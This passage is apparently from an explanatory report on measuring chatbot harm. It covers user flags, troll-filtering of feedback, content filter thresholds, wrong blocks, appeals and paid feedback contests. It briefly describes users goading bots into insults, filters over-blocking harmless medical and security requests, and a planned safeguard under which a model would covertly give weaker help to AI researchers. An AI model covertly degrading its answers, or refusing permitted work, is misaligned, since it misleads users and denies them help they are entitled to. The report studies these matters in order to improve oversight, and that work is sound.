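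The choice of which messages to judge matters more. Xu and colleagues report that crowdworkers judged about 13,000 messages from people and the bot together, but do not explain in their account of the task how they chose those messages. If they had picked mostly hostile conversations, 1.1% would be too high and the estimate of recall too low. Crowdworkers called 85.5% of bot messages good in standard conversations, 77.2% in adversarial ones and 83.1% overall. These figures imply that about 29% of the judged bot messages came from adversarial conversations, which matches the share among all bot messages. The sample therefore had the right mix of standard and adversarial conversations, though it could still be unrepresentative in other ways.

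The sample was also small for such a rare event. Roughly 6,000 of the judged messages seem to have come from the bot, so the 1.1% represents about 65 messages. With a random sample of that size, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 1.4%, and the limit on recall anywhere from about 3% to 5%.

Finally, some users may have reported an insult under another label, such as "other" or "off topic". The calculation leaves those reports out, so recall across all the labels could be higher than 4%. By the same method, however, users gave a thumbs-down to only about 6% of the messages that crowdworkers would have called bad for any reason. Most users who got a poor answer carried on or left without reporting it. The feedback form may be part of the reason, but BlenderBot's was short and sat beside every message.

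### Why the flag rate does not measure prevalence

A company can be badly misled if it uses its flag rate to track changes in harm. In the BlenderBot data, users flagged almost the same share of bot messages as inappropriate in standard conversations (0.099%) as in adversarial ones (0.104%). Crowdworkers labeled 0.59% of the messages inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones, a rate about four times as high.

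The result held when the researchers repeated the analysis with cut-offs of 2% and 1% instead of 5%. The flag rates stayed within a hundredth of a percentage point of each other, while crowdworkers found about six times as many inappropriate messages in the adversarial group.

A simple identity explains how this can happen:

flag rate = prevalence × recall ÷ precision

The flag rate rises when the bot produces more harm, but also when users report a larger share of it or flag more harmless messages. In the adversarial conversations, more of the bot's messages were inappropriate but users flagged a smaller share of them, so the flag rate was nearly the same as in standard conversations. Based on the percentages above, users flagged at most about 9% of the inappropriate messages in standard conversations and about 2% in adversarial ones.

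The data do not show why adversarial users reported less. People who goad a bot into an insult want that result, so they have little reason to complain about it. Adversarial users also pressed thumbs-up less often than other users, so they may have been less interested in giving feedback.

The higher recall in standard conversations is mildly encouraging for a company that cares most about non-adversarial use. With the stricter 2% cut-off, the limit for standard conversations rises to about 18%, but that figure is based on perhaps nine inappropriate messages in the judged sample, so it would be rash to rely on it.

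Flag rates can also change over time when the chatbot does not. A company may double its rate by making the flag button easier to find, and publicity can change who uses the product. Before launching BlenderBot 3, Meta tested it with visitors recruited through a small advertising campaign. They set off the content filter much less often than those who came after the press coverage. Many of the later conversations were about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive.

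User flags can still show the direction of a change when the change is large. Xu and colleagues retrained the model with the deployment data and called the result BlenderBot 3x. The share of answers that crowdworkers rated inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%, and the share that users flagged as inappropriate fell from 0.15% to 0.07%. For nonsensical answers, however, the crowdworkers' rate fell from 4.6% to 2.5% while the users' rate rose from 0.38% to 0.52%. The user figures come from only 957 conversations, so they include only a handful of flags for inappropriate messages.

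### An earlier sample with higher agreement

In an early test reported in the launch paper by Shuster and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes, compared with about half in the later study.

Most of the difference could come from how the researchers counted votes. In the launch paper, a single dislike among three crowdworkers counted as agreement with the user's dislike, while the later study required two. Suppose that each worker independently had a 41% chance of disliking a message that a user had disliked. At least one of the three would then dislike it 79% of the time, but a majority would do so only 37% of the time. Real workers tend to agree with one another more than this, so the gap would be smaller. Agreement with likes rose, as expected, from 70% when one objection could overrule the user to about 90% when it took two. A quoted agreement rate for user reports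 should therefore include the voting rule.

The early sample was also too small to reveal much about harm. Users flagged 0.04% of 15,088 messages from a small version of the model as rude or inappropriate (about six messages), and 0.16% of 9,197 messages from the full-sized version (about fifteen). The larger model's flag rate was four times as high, but in automated tests without the outer content filter, it gave fewer unsafe answers than the small one in three settings out of four. Shuster and colleagues caution that they collected the two sets of flags at different times and that the sets may not be comparable.

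### Flags in a mental health tool

A higher flag rate comes from a tool that helps people reframe negative thoughts. Sharma, Rushton and colleagues tested it on the website of the charity Mental Health America (*Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*, 2024). A participant typed in a thought such as "I'll never complete my PhD", and a language model suggested three alternatives that were more balanced. Each suggestion had a button labelled "Flag inappropriate".

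Participants flagged 301 of 46,593 suggestions, or 0.65%. That is more than six times BlenderBot's rate, but the tool may not have been more harmful. Participants were choosing between three short texts about their own distress, so they probably read more closely than someone chatting to pass the time. The consent form had also warned them that some suggestions might be upsetting.

The researchers read the flagged suggestions and found a few dozen in which the model had repeated the person's harsh judgement of themselves, as in "I may be a 'failure', but I'm still trying my best." This discovery is useful because repeating someone's words usually shows understanding, and there would be no reason for a content filter to block it. A few dozen reports were enough to identify a fault the developers could work on, though the developers could not tell from them how common it was.

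Sharma and colleagues also noted that none of the flagged suggestions mentioned suicide or self-harm, and took this as a sign that their filters for those subjects probably worked. This is weak evidence because nobody judged the suggestions that participants left unflagged, so recall is unknown. If recall was as low as BlenderBot's, participants would have left most such failures unflagged.

A flag on one sentence also cannot show how a person felt at the end. Among 1,922 participants who rated their emotions before and after using the tool, 7.8% felt worse afterwards, most of them by one point on a ten-point scale, though the tool may not have been the cause. Far fewer participants may have flagged anything. The 46,593 suggestions work out to exactly three for each of the 15,531 participants in the analysis, so if all the flags came from these participants, at most 2% of them flagged anything.

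### Dishonest and careless feedback

Some users send false feedback on purpose. They may want to teach the chatbot to be offensive or flag everything for fun. Meta expected this, and *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tests ways to filter such users out. The paper calls honest users "helpers" and everyone else, including careless users, "trolls".

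The experiment used messages that crowdworkers had labelled as safe or unsafe. The researchers assigned about ten messages to each imaginary user and changed the labels to imitate different kinds of troll. They then trained a small classifier on 200 messages, half of them from trolls, and tested it on 1,000 messages with correct labels.

The researchers look for labels that conflict with the rest of the data. They divide the training messages into several parts, train a model on all but one, and use it to predict the labels in the remaining part. One filter removes each label that disagrees with the prediction. Another counts each user's disagreements and removes everything from users who have too many. The most successful filter first removes everything from the worst users, then removes doubtful labels from the rest.

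| Users in the training data | Error without filtering | Error after filtering by user and label |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% |
| Half reverse most of their labels | 31% | 12% |
| Half mark everything as unsafe | 22% | 10% |
| Half mark everything as safe | 21% | 10% |
| Half label carelessly | 16% | 8% |
| Half send only subtle unsafe text, marked as safe | 21% | 28% |

Checking the user as well as the label helps because trolls tend to repeat themselves. When half the users reversed most of their labels, removing single labels only reduced the error from 31% to 19%. However, filtering made the result worse for the users in the last row of the table, whom Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls. They write unsafe messages that contain no obvious bad words and always mark them as safe. A model trained on such data learns to accept the false labels, so the filter removes the wrong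 data.

A gentler version gives each label a score and removes those below a threshold:

score = α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other labels)

Trust is the probability the model gives to the label the user chose, and α sets how much weight trust in that single label gets relative to average trust in the user's other labels. Suppose the model puts the chance that a message is unsafe at 10%, a user marks it unsafe, and α is one half. If trust in the user's other labels averages 0.8, the score is 0.45. If it averages 0.2, the score is 0.15. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the reliable user's label and drop the unreliable user's. This method reduced the error to 15%, compared with 12% for the combined filter.

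These filters are better suited to selecting training data than to handling reports. When half the users reversed most of their labels, only 54% of what the combined filter removed was troll data. A training set with thousands of labels can lose some honest ones with little harm, but a discarded label could be the only report of a dangerous answer. The method also counts disagreement with the model against a user, which penalizes people who report a new kind of harm. A company could use such a score to decide which reports staff read first, and still have them check a sample of the lowest-ranked ones. Scoring a user requires several reports from the same account, which the company won't have if people report once or anonymously.

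It is hard to say how much of the BlenderBot feedback was dishonest. Crowdworkers disagreed with 50% of the "inappropriate" flags from adversarial conversations and 44% of those from standard ones. The gap would probably be wider if trolls had caused most of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback may have been genuine even in adversarial conversations.

Filtering also made little difference when the researchers used the feedback to train a classifier. The classifier predicted whether people would call a message good, so that its predictions could serve as a reward signal, a score that makes some answers more likely in training and others less likely. It was right 80.7% of the time when trained on users' ratings, 82.0% after the researchers removed the feedback of suspicious users, and 88.8% when trained on crowdworkers' judgements. In a further comparison,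 training on fewer than 2,000 crowdworker judgements gave slightly better results than training on about 80,000 user ratings. The test favoured the crowdworkers' judgements because other crowdworkers had supplied the correct answers. Still, the results suggest that honest disagreement and hasty clicks were a bigger problem than malice, or that the filter missed most of the malice.

### Newer evidence on noisy feedback

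*Who's in Charge?* (2026) makes a related comparison for a current chatbot. It classifies conversations with Claude by their potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting the user's beliefs, and compares the share of ratings that are thumbs-up in those conversations with the share in all rated conversations. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and there is no way to tell from them how many users saw a problem but gave no rating, so recall can't be estimated as it roughly can for BlenderBot.

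Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied what users type instead of what they click. They used two public collections of chat logs and read 109 conversations closely. They counted a message as feedback if the user praised an answer, pointed out a mistake, asked for clarification or rephrased a request because the first answer had missed the point. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback. BlenderBot's users rated fewer than one message in twenty, so a company that counts only clicks misses most of the feedback its users give.

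These remarks are hard to collect, though. When Liu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o mini, search full conversations for feedback, it found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was actually feedback. The content of the feedback was also unreliable. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, partly because some users thanked the chatbot for going along with improper requests. Training a model on the substance of users' complaints improved its answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

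*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) disputes the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be of much use. The researchers planted four kinds of error, one at a time, in each of 500 good answers, producing 2,000 faulty ones. In one example, they changed an instruction to delete inactive users from a database so that it would delete all users. They then asked language models to improve the answers, with and without a comment from a simulated user. A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without it. A small model fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without.

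The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The large model resolved 89% of the complaints when it saw them and 70% when it didn't. This evidence is weaker because the software that judged whether an answer resolved a complaint agreed with human annotators only slightly better than chance. The real feedback also had to be sorted first, and a language model judged that 47.9% of it would apply to everyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest was personal. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and only later mentioned wanting it vegan.

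The most useful finding for people who handle reports is that language models, used as judges, often fail to recognize a corrected response. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real cases in which a response written with the user's feedback resolved the complaint and one written without it did not, and asked a strong model which was better. It chose the corrected response in 34% of cases when the large model had written both, and in 54% when the small one had. It did better with planted errors, where the right answer was clearer, but still missed many corrections. Another test suggests that models have more trouble judging errors they cannot fix unaided. The large model judged correctly 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix unaided, and 72.2% of the time on errors it could fix only after a user had pointed them out.

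The experiments dealt mostly with errors in coding, maths and logic, so they don't show how well a model would judge reports of harm. But a company that uses a language model for triage should expect it to reject some valid reports, particularly about faults the model would not have noticed itself. The judge in these comparisons saw the two answers without the user's complaint, so a triage system should at least show the model what the user wrote. Staff should also read some of the reports it rejects.

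## Collecting reports of content filter mistakes

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it asked users to report content filter mistakes. Such reports need to be handled separately because users complain about false positives, which they can see, much more readily than about false negatives. A developer who adjusts the filter to satisfy the complaints can therefore let more harmful content through without noticing.

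### How a content filter works

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the filter that OpenAI offered through its Moderation API, a small language model that scored text for eight categories of unwanted content. Five categories covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three covered the worst forms of these, such as sexual content involving minors. Each score ran from 0 to 1 and estimated how likely the text was to belong in that category.

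Software then compares each score with a threshold, a cut-off the developer chooses. A text passes if it scores below every threshold, but if it scores above one, the user gets a warning or a block. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company scans prompts, answers and uploaded files this way. It may also stop the user from sharing the chat and, in rare cases, ban the account. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company's filters are versions of Claude and that it can run several at once, each to detect a different harm.

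Some filters now send flagged requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, are sent to the older GPT-5.2 if they look like preparation for a cyberattack. The user still gets an answer, but it may be worse.

### Moving the threshold

The invented scores below are for violence. No threshold handles all five messages correctly.

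| Message | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct death threat | 0.95 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Murder scene for a novel | 0.70 | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Passes |
| Historian's question about a massacre | 0.55 | Wrongly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Passes |
| Death threat in slang | 0.40 | Blocked | Missed | Missed |
| Soup recipe | 0.02 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

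Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches the slang threat but flags the novelist and the historian. Raising it to 0.8 helps the two writers but misses the threat. To reduce both kinds of error, the developer has to make the scores more accurate. An early version of OpenAI's filter, for example, gave the words "black women." a high hate score. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 artificial examples in which a phrase such as "is selfish" followed either a group of people or an object, to teach the model that neither a group's name nor a negative word is hateful on its own. On a measure of hate detection where 1 is perfect, the model improved from 0.417 to 0.551.

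Better scores are hard to get when harmful and harmless requests look alike. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested filters that read a language model's internal activity. At the main thresholds, they blocked most of the harmless requests that closely matched harmful ones. Other versions blocked fewer of these harmless requests but missed many harmful ones.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model because it feared the new model could help someone build a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew this would frustrate people with legitimate questions. It uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it still blocks. In August, it rewrote the filter's rules with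 advice from experts, retrained the filter and reported about 85% fewer diversions in its own tests.

Anthropic also checked that the new filter still generally caught dangerous requests, but it published no miss rate. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better scores and how much from a smaller margin. Anthropic later chose a wider margin for cybersecurity with Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking.

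When a message must pass through several filters, their mistakes add up. If seven independent filters each wrongly block 1% of acceptable messages, together they block nearly 7%. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, estimates that its own seven layers would wrongly block 7.8% if each could block a message alone. This estimate comes from a model, not from measured use. The paper proposes letting most single flags raise a running risk score without blocking anything, which brings the modelled rate below 3%.

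### What developers disclose about wrong blocks

Few published figures show how often filters make mistakes in ordinary use. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested a filter designed to block attempts to extract dangerous information and found that it would refuse an extra 0.38% of a random sample of 5,000 Claude conversations, or about 19. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be lower.

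More often, companies report an improvement without giving the error rate they started from. In September 2025, Anthropic said that it had cut false positives from its weapons filters by a factor of ten since it first described the filters. A tenfold cut could leave one wrong block in a hundred messages or one in ten thousand. OpenAI's transparency report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act has a section on accuracy and possible error, which cites a 42% improvement in the company's moderation model on an internal test but gives no rate of wrong blocks.

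OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned users to expect mistakes. OpenAI expects its cyber safeguards to affect only a "small portion of traffic", but that may include most of what a security engineer sends. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned before the release of GPT-6 Astra that safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding.

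Tests can't establish how often filters in real products wrongly block harmless prompts, because the results vary too much with the choice of prompts. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a research filter wrongly flagged an average of 1.1% to 1.4% of harmless prompts, depending on the underlying model. It flagged no coding prompts but 3% to 6% of those in a set of general instructions. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a filter that blocked 76% to 81% of harmless prompts chosen for their difficulty. The paper cautions against treating near-zero rates on easy prompts as evidence that filters in real products rarely block too much.

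### Why most complaints are about wrong blocks

A user whose harmless question is blocked notices immediately and has a reason to complain. When the filter fails to block harmful content, the user sees an ordinary answer and may not know that the filter should have stopped it. A user who wanted the forbidden content has a reason not to report the mistake, since a report could help fix the filter. The person most likely to object may be someone outside the conversation, such as the target of a threatening letter that the chatbot helped write.

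An invented example shows how much this can skew the evidence. Suppose users send one million messages, and 0.1% of them violate the rules. The filter catches 90% of the violations and wrongly blocks 1% of the acceptable messages. Of blocked users, 5% complain, whether or not the block was correct. Users report 1% of the violations the filter misses.

| What happened | Messages | Reports to the developer |
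|---|---|---|
| Violating message, correctly blocked | 900 | 45 |
| Acceptable message, wrongly blocked | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Violating message, missed | 100 | 1 |
| Acceptable message, correctly passed | 989,010 | 0 |

The developer receives about 545 complaints about blocks, some 45 of them about correct blocks, and one report of a miss. Most of the blocks are mistakes, as the complaints suggest. Only 900 of 10,890 are correct, or about 8%, although the filter handles 99% of all messages properly. Acceptable messages are so much more common than harmful ones that wrongly blocking 1% of them produces far more mistaken blocks than correct ones.

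That 8% depends heavily on how rare violations are. When Markov and colleagues labelled a random sample of text from OpenAI's services, 3.4% fell into at least one forbidden category. At that rate, 76% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. Single serious categories are much rarer, and the researchers found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled prompts. A self-harm filter can therefore be worth having even if most of its blocks are mistakes.

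Complaint rates also differ between groups. Professionals notice a pattern of blocks and know where to complain. After Fable 5's release, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, said publicly that it rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. A patient who gets a poor answer to a single question about a blood test is unlikely to post about it.

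Some interventions produce no complaints because users cannot see them. Anthropic had planned for Fable 5 to give less effective help with certain AI research without telling the user. After an outcry, it apologised and made the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). If the safeguard had stayed hidden, a researcher who got a wrongly weakened answer would have blamed the model, and the filter team would have received no report of the mistake.

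### What happens when complaints set the threshold

Suppose the developer in the example raises the threshold to reduce the complaints. The filter now wrongly blocks 0.2% of acceptable messages instead of 1%, but it catches only 60% of violations instead of 90%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks | 9,990 | 1,998 |
| Misses | 100 | 400 |
| Complaints about blocks | about 545 | about 130 |
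| Reports of misses | 1 | 4 |

Complaints fall by three quarters, and the team may well celebrate. Misses have quadrupled, but the only sign of this is three extra reports, which could easily be due to chance.

The change may still be right. It spares about 27 people a wrong block for each additional miss, which is probably a good tradeoff if the misses are swear words and a terrible one if they are instructions for making a pathogen. The developer can't judge this from the complaints, because they contain no information about the 300 new misses.

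People who want forbidden content can also get the filter loosened by objecting to every correct block, if the developer counts objections without reading them. The opposite mistake happens when the press reports on a single harmful message the filter missed, and the company tightens the filter without checking how many harmless messages it will now block.

### Checking both sides of the threshold

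The safer procedure starts with separate random samples of blocked and passed messages. Reviewers label each message without seeing the filter's decision, so that it doesn't influence them. The blocked sample shows how many blocks are wrong, including those nobody complained about, and the passed sample shows what the filter misses.

Misses are hard to find because they are rare among the messages a filter passes. In the example, only 100 of 989,110 passed messages are misses, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one. To find more violations, Markov and colleagues combined a random sample with messages that had high scores and messages that scored near 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the messages chosen this way were violations, compared with 3.4% of a purely random sample. They were looking for training data, but a developer can use the same idea to estimate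 the number of misses if it corrects for the uneven sampling.

Suppose 20,000 of the passed messages scored just below the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 misses. Reviewers label 5,000 of them, a quarter of the group, and find 20 violations, so they multiply by four to estimate 80. They also label 5,000 of the remaining 969,110 messages and most likely find no violations, but the true share could still be as high as 0.06%, or about 580 messages. Threats in unfamiliar slang can score close to zero, so sampling near the threshold won't reveal them. The developer needs other ways to search unreported conversations for those threats.

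The check requires less labeling when the developer only wants to compare two settings. The developer can run the proposed filter silently beside the current one and label messages on which the two disagree. In the example, raising the threshold would release 8,292 messages that the current setting blocks, 300 of them violations. A random sample of 500 of those messages would contain about 18 violations, enough to estimate how many violations the change would let through before any user is exposed to it.

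Reviewers also make mistakes, which can go unnoticed because violations are rare. A careless reviewer who marks everything acceptable will still agree with an auditor on nearly every message. Markov and colleagues therefore audited each category separately, checking ten messages that reviewers had labelled as violations and ten that the model had scored above 50%. Some messages can't be labelled with certainty. Anthropic cut off several users whose work resembled bioweapons research without knowing whether they meant any harm, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Reviewers need an "unclear" option for such cases, or the error rate will look more precise than it is.

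Complaints become useful once the developer has these samples. The developer can then group complaints by topic and language and compare the number in each group with the number of blocks in that group, because a raw count mostly shows which topics are popular. Staff should assign the topics themselves. OpenAI notes in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that reported content sometimes breaks a different rule from the one the reporter chose.

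Filter mistakes need to be checked separately for each language, because people whose language the filter handles poorly may also struggle with the complaint form. Only about 5% of the training samples for OpenAI's 2022 filter were in languages other than English, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested it in those languages. By 2024 OpenAI reported large gains in other languages, including Polish and Vietnamese, but a language's average score can still hide failures in a dialect or on a sensitive topic.

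Staff also need to establish whether the filter was involved. The *OpenAI Content Policy Misapplication Archive*, a collection on OpenAI's user forum, mostly contains cases where ChatGPT itself declined. In one, it would not name the figure in a well-known religious artwork, and changing the filter's threshold would not have changed that answer. Each complaint should therefore include the filter's scores, its version and the action it took, which the system can attach automatically.

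When users report many similar mistakes, their reports can point to a better fix than changing the filter's threshold. IBM ran a detector for subtle hate speech in an experimental tool with more than 25,000 internal users, who found that it often flagged innocent text. Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs*, traced the problem to overconfidence on kinds of text that were scarce in the training data. They added harmless news headlines to that data, with promising early results. They also let the detector give no verdict when both labels were plausible. This improved its accuracy score on the remaining text by 3%, but somebody still has to decide what happens to the text without a verdict.

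Before releasing a repaired filter, the developer should retest it on known violations and on acceptable messages that resemble them. Ordinary harmless prompts are not enough, because *The Entanglement Wall* found that filters that rarely blocked the harmless prompts in one test much more often blocked legitimate questions about the same subjects as the harmful prompts. Even the better filters used for comparison blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 such questions.

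### Appeals and exemptions

An appeal asks the company to reverse a decision, whereas a complaint about a block may only help future users. Companies offer appeals mainly for heavier penalties. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* invites users to contest enforcement actions by email or through support, and people who build customised versions of ChatGPT can appeal inside the product. OpenAI says a person reviews appeals against account closures, but one user, a recruiter, doubts it. In a forum post titled *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, the recruiter describes losing an account after pasting in security specialists' résumés, then receiving a form reply to the appeal. Nobody has verified this story, but a reply explaining the decision would have answered the recruiter's doubt about whether a person had reviewed the appeal.

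Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. The company reversed about 11% of the bans that people appealed, up from about 4% in the second half of 2024, according to figures in its *Platform Security* (2025). In both periods, there was roughly one appeal for every 30 bans.

Based on these numbers, the share of wrong bans would be 0.4% if every wrongly banned user appealed and won. It would be 11%, or about 1.2 million accounts, if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans. The true share is probably well below 11%, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal and the total may include many throwaway accounts. The figures also don't measure the content filter's error rate, since Anthropic bans accounts for other reasons too, such as registration from an unsupported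 country.

Users usually get a workaround when a single message is blocked. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* suggests rewording the message, switching to an older model or sending feedback, and advises against including strings of code that resemble a cipher. But someone who rewords a question successfully has little reason to report the block. The developer could find some of these unreported blocks by looking for blocked messages followed within a minute or two by a similar one that passed. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, Anthropic similarly advises companies that build on its models to log blocked requests, look for patterns and report wrong blocks to support.

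Agents, which carry out tasks on the user's behalf, need a slightly different remedy because a wrong block can interrupt work halfway. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* treats a pause as a reason to check rather than as proof of wrongdoing. It tells users to read the findings behind the pause, compare them with their request, and continue only if that option is available and they are sure.

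People whose work regularly sets off a filter can sometimes get an exemption. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber places fewer restrictions on approved security professionals doing defensive work on systems they are authorised to test. Anthropic has similar programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and aims to decide on cyber applications within two business days, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Exemptions help these users without loosening the filter for everybody. But they also remove some of the best-informed complainants from the data, so complaints may fall even if the filter has not improved for anyone else.

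### When a wrong block does harm

For someone who needs medical information, a wrongly blocked question can be a more dangerous mistake than a harmful request that the filter misses. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter, it said that far fewer everyday health questions would be diverted, such as how to interpret lab results or understand symptoms. The original filter had therefore been diverting such questions for about two months. Opus 5, a capable model, answered them instead, which limited the harm. If the filter had returned only an error message, those users would have received no answer. Anthropic did not say in its account whether anyone was worse off.

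Social media moderation is a partial parallel to chatbot filtering. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent reviewer of platforms' moderation decisions, found that mistakes had led to the removal of vital health information, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. A blocked chatbot answer affects one person rather than the many readers a removed post can affect, but that person may have needed the answer that day.

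A filter can mistakenly flag people in crisis because they use the words it is meant to detect. OpenAI's 2022 self-harm category covered graphic descriptions as well as encouragement, so someone who described an injury to ask for help could trigger it. Markov and colleagues also warned that filters produce more false positives in discussions of groups that are frequent targets of hate, and that the word "gay" could raise the hate score. A gay teenager who asks what to do about abuse at school might see a warning about hateful content. It is hard to know how often either mistake happens, because a distressed person may close the window without reporting it.

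For health and crisis topics, the developer should relabel a larger share of blocked messages than the number of complaints would suggest. It should also plan what the user sees after a block. If the subject is self-harm, the chatbot can withhold a dangerous detail and still offer support and a crisis line number, with the report button underneath for anyone able to use it.

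## Setting the rules of a paid feedback contest

Users who press a feedback button or complain about a blocked message usually get a thank-you at most. A developer who wants longer and more careful reports can offer prizes for them, but people will then send whatever the rules reward. OpenAI faced this problem with the ChatGPT Feedback Contest. It had a few precedents, including a 2021 competition to find bias in Twitter's algorithms, which OpenAI cited in the launch post.

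### The rules of the ChatGPT contest

OpenAI accepted entries from 30 November to 31 December 2022 and set aside January 2023 for judging. Up to twenty people could win $500 each in credit for its developer service, known as API credits. Entrants described a problematic answer from ChatGPT, such as a harmful or untruthful one, and sent it in through the feedback form. They could enter as often as they liked but could win only once. Three OpenAI employees judged the entries on three criteria, each worth 33% of the score:

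- The entry helps OpenAI understand risks or harms that could occur in real-world, non-adversarial use.
- The entry is novel or gives OpenAI a better understanding of the system. It might raise a new risk, suggest a new way to reduce one, or change OpenAI's view of how likely a risk is.
- The entry points to new ways for OpenAI to get feedback from a larger set of stakeholders, meaning people with an interest in how the chatbot behaves.

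If two entries tied, the one with the higher score on non-adversarial harm won.

OpenAI presumably included the stakeholder criterion to get advice on reaching people who would never fill in its form. That is reasonable, but it makes a third of the score depend on something other than the harm reported. The rules set no scale, but if the judges marked each criterion out of ten, a report that described a dangerous and unknown harm but didn't discuss stakeholders could get ten for harm, ten for novelty and zero for stakeholders, an average of 6.7. It would rank below a middling report that got seven on every criterion.

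The tie-break fits OpenAI's stated interest in harm that occurs in ordinary use. But it only matters when two totals are equal, whereas a larger weight would have favoured reports of such harm in every comparison. The criteria also omit how severe the harm is and whether anyone can reproduce it.

### What an entry was worth

OpenAI's prizes totaled at most $10,000 in credits. If it awarded all twenty prizes and every entrant had the same chance of winning, expected winnings were $10 per entrant with 1,000 entrants and $1 with 10,000. These entrant counts are assumptions, because OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed the real number. A report with the full conversation, an explanation and a few repeat attempts could easily take an hour, so the pay was poor in either case.

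People do not always calculate this way. In the laboratory experiments in *Contests with entry fees*, participants competed in groups of two or three. They bid significantly more than theory predicted, and when the fee was higher, more of them entered than predicted. Participants also overspend in most other contest experiments. Some people would also have entered ChatGPT's contest out of curiosity or concern, or in the hope that OpenAI would notice them.

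Entrants also differ in how much they expect to win, which the average doesn't show. Someone who expects a 20% chance of winning, probably an experienced tester, values an entry at $100. A user who has found one bad answer by chance doesn't know whether it is unusual enough to win.

The form of the prize also favoured technical people. Winners could not sell the credits, give them away or exchange them for cash, and they had to pay any tax due. The prize might have been worth nothing to a nurse who does not write software. Anthropic's *Built with Claude Contest Official Rules*, for a later contest that was not about harm, describes a $600 prize paid as a subscription or API credits, depending on the winner's plan. Cash would suit almost everyone, though it would probably cost the company more than credits with the same face value.

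Public recognition can replace part of a cash reward. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) models companies that pay outsiders to find security flaws. In that model, each extra dollar's worth of recognition lets the company cut its cash reward by 50 cents. But being named can deter people whose reports reveal a diagnosis or a family quarrel. OpenAI reserved the right to publish winners' names and entries on its website, which may have deterred some people with the most serious experiences to report.

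A contest that accepts unlimited entries but limits each entrant to one prize does little to discourage weak entries, and it gives the best entrants less reason to write up a second fault. Suppose the prize is $500 and each of an entrant's weak reports has a 2% chance of winning. The first report is worth $10 on average, and the tenth still adds more than $8 because the other nine have probably all lost. Now suppose a skilled tester finds two serious faults, each with a 60% chance of winning. The first report is worth $300, but the second adds only $120 because it pays only if the first loses.

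### How prizes change what people send

In non-adversarial use, people come across harmful outputs without looking for them. A prize may encourage these people to report what they saw, but it also encourages others to search for harmful outputs, which is not ordinary use. A tester who asks the questions that patients ask, for example, can still find faults that patients would encounter.

Points for novelty favour rare finds. Suppose a chatbot often gives the wrong interval between doses of a common painkiller, and also invents a legal threat when a tenant asks for a rhyming complaint to a landlord. The dosing error can hurt far more people, but the judges may already know about it, while the invented threat will probably surprise them. Common harms could still earn points in OpenAI's contest, because evidence about the likelihood of a risk counted under the same criterion as novelty. However,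 users can rarely supply such evidence because they see only their own conversations. The organiser can better estimate how common a fault is by counting how many entrants describe it.

Sponsors can also pay more for severe harms, as software companies commonly do for security flaws. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that Google received more high-value reports after it raised its rewards in July 2024, by up to 200% for the flaws with the highest impact. Higher pay can therefore direct people's effort when the sponsor can define in advance what counts as a valuable find.

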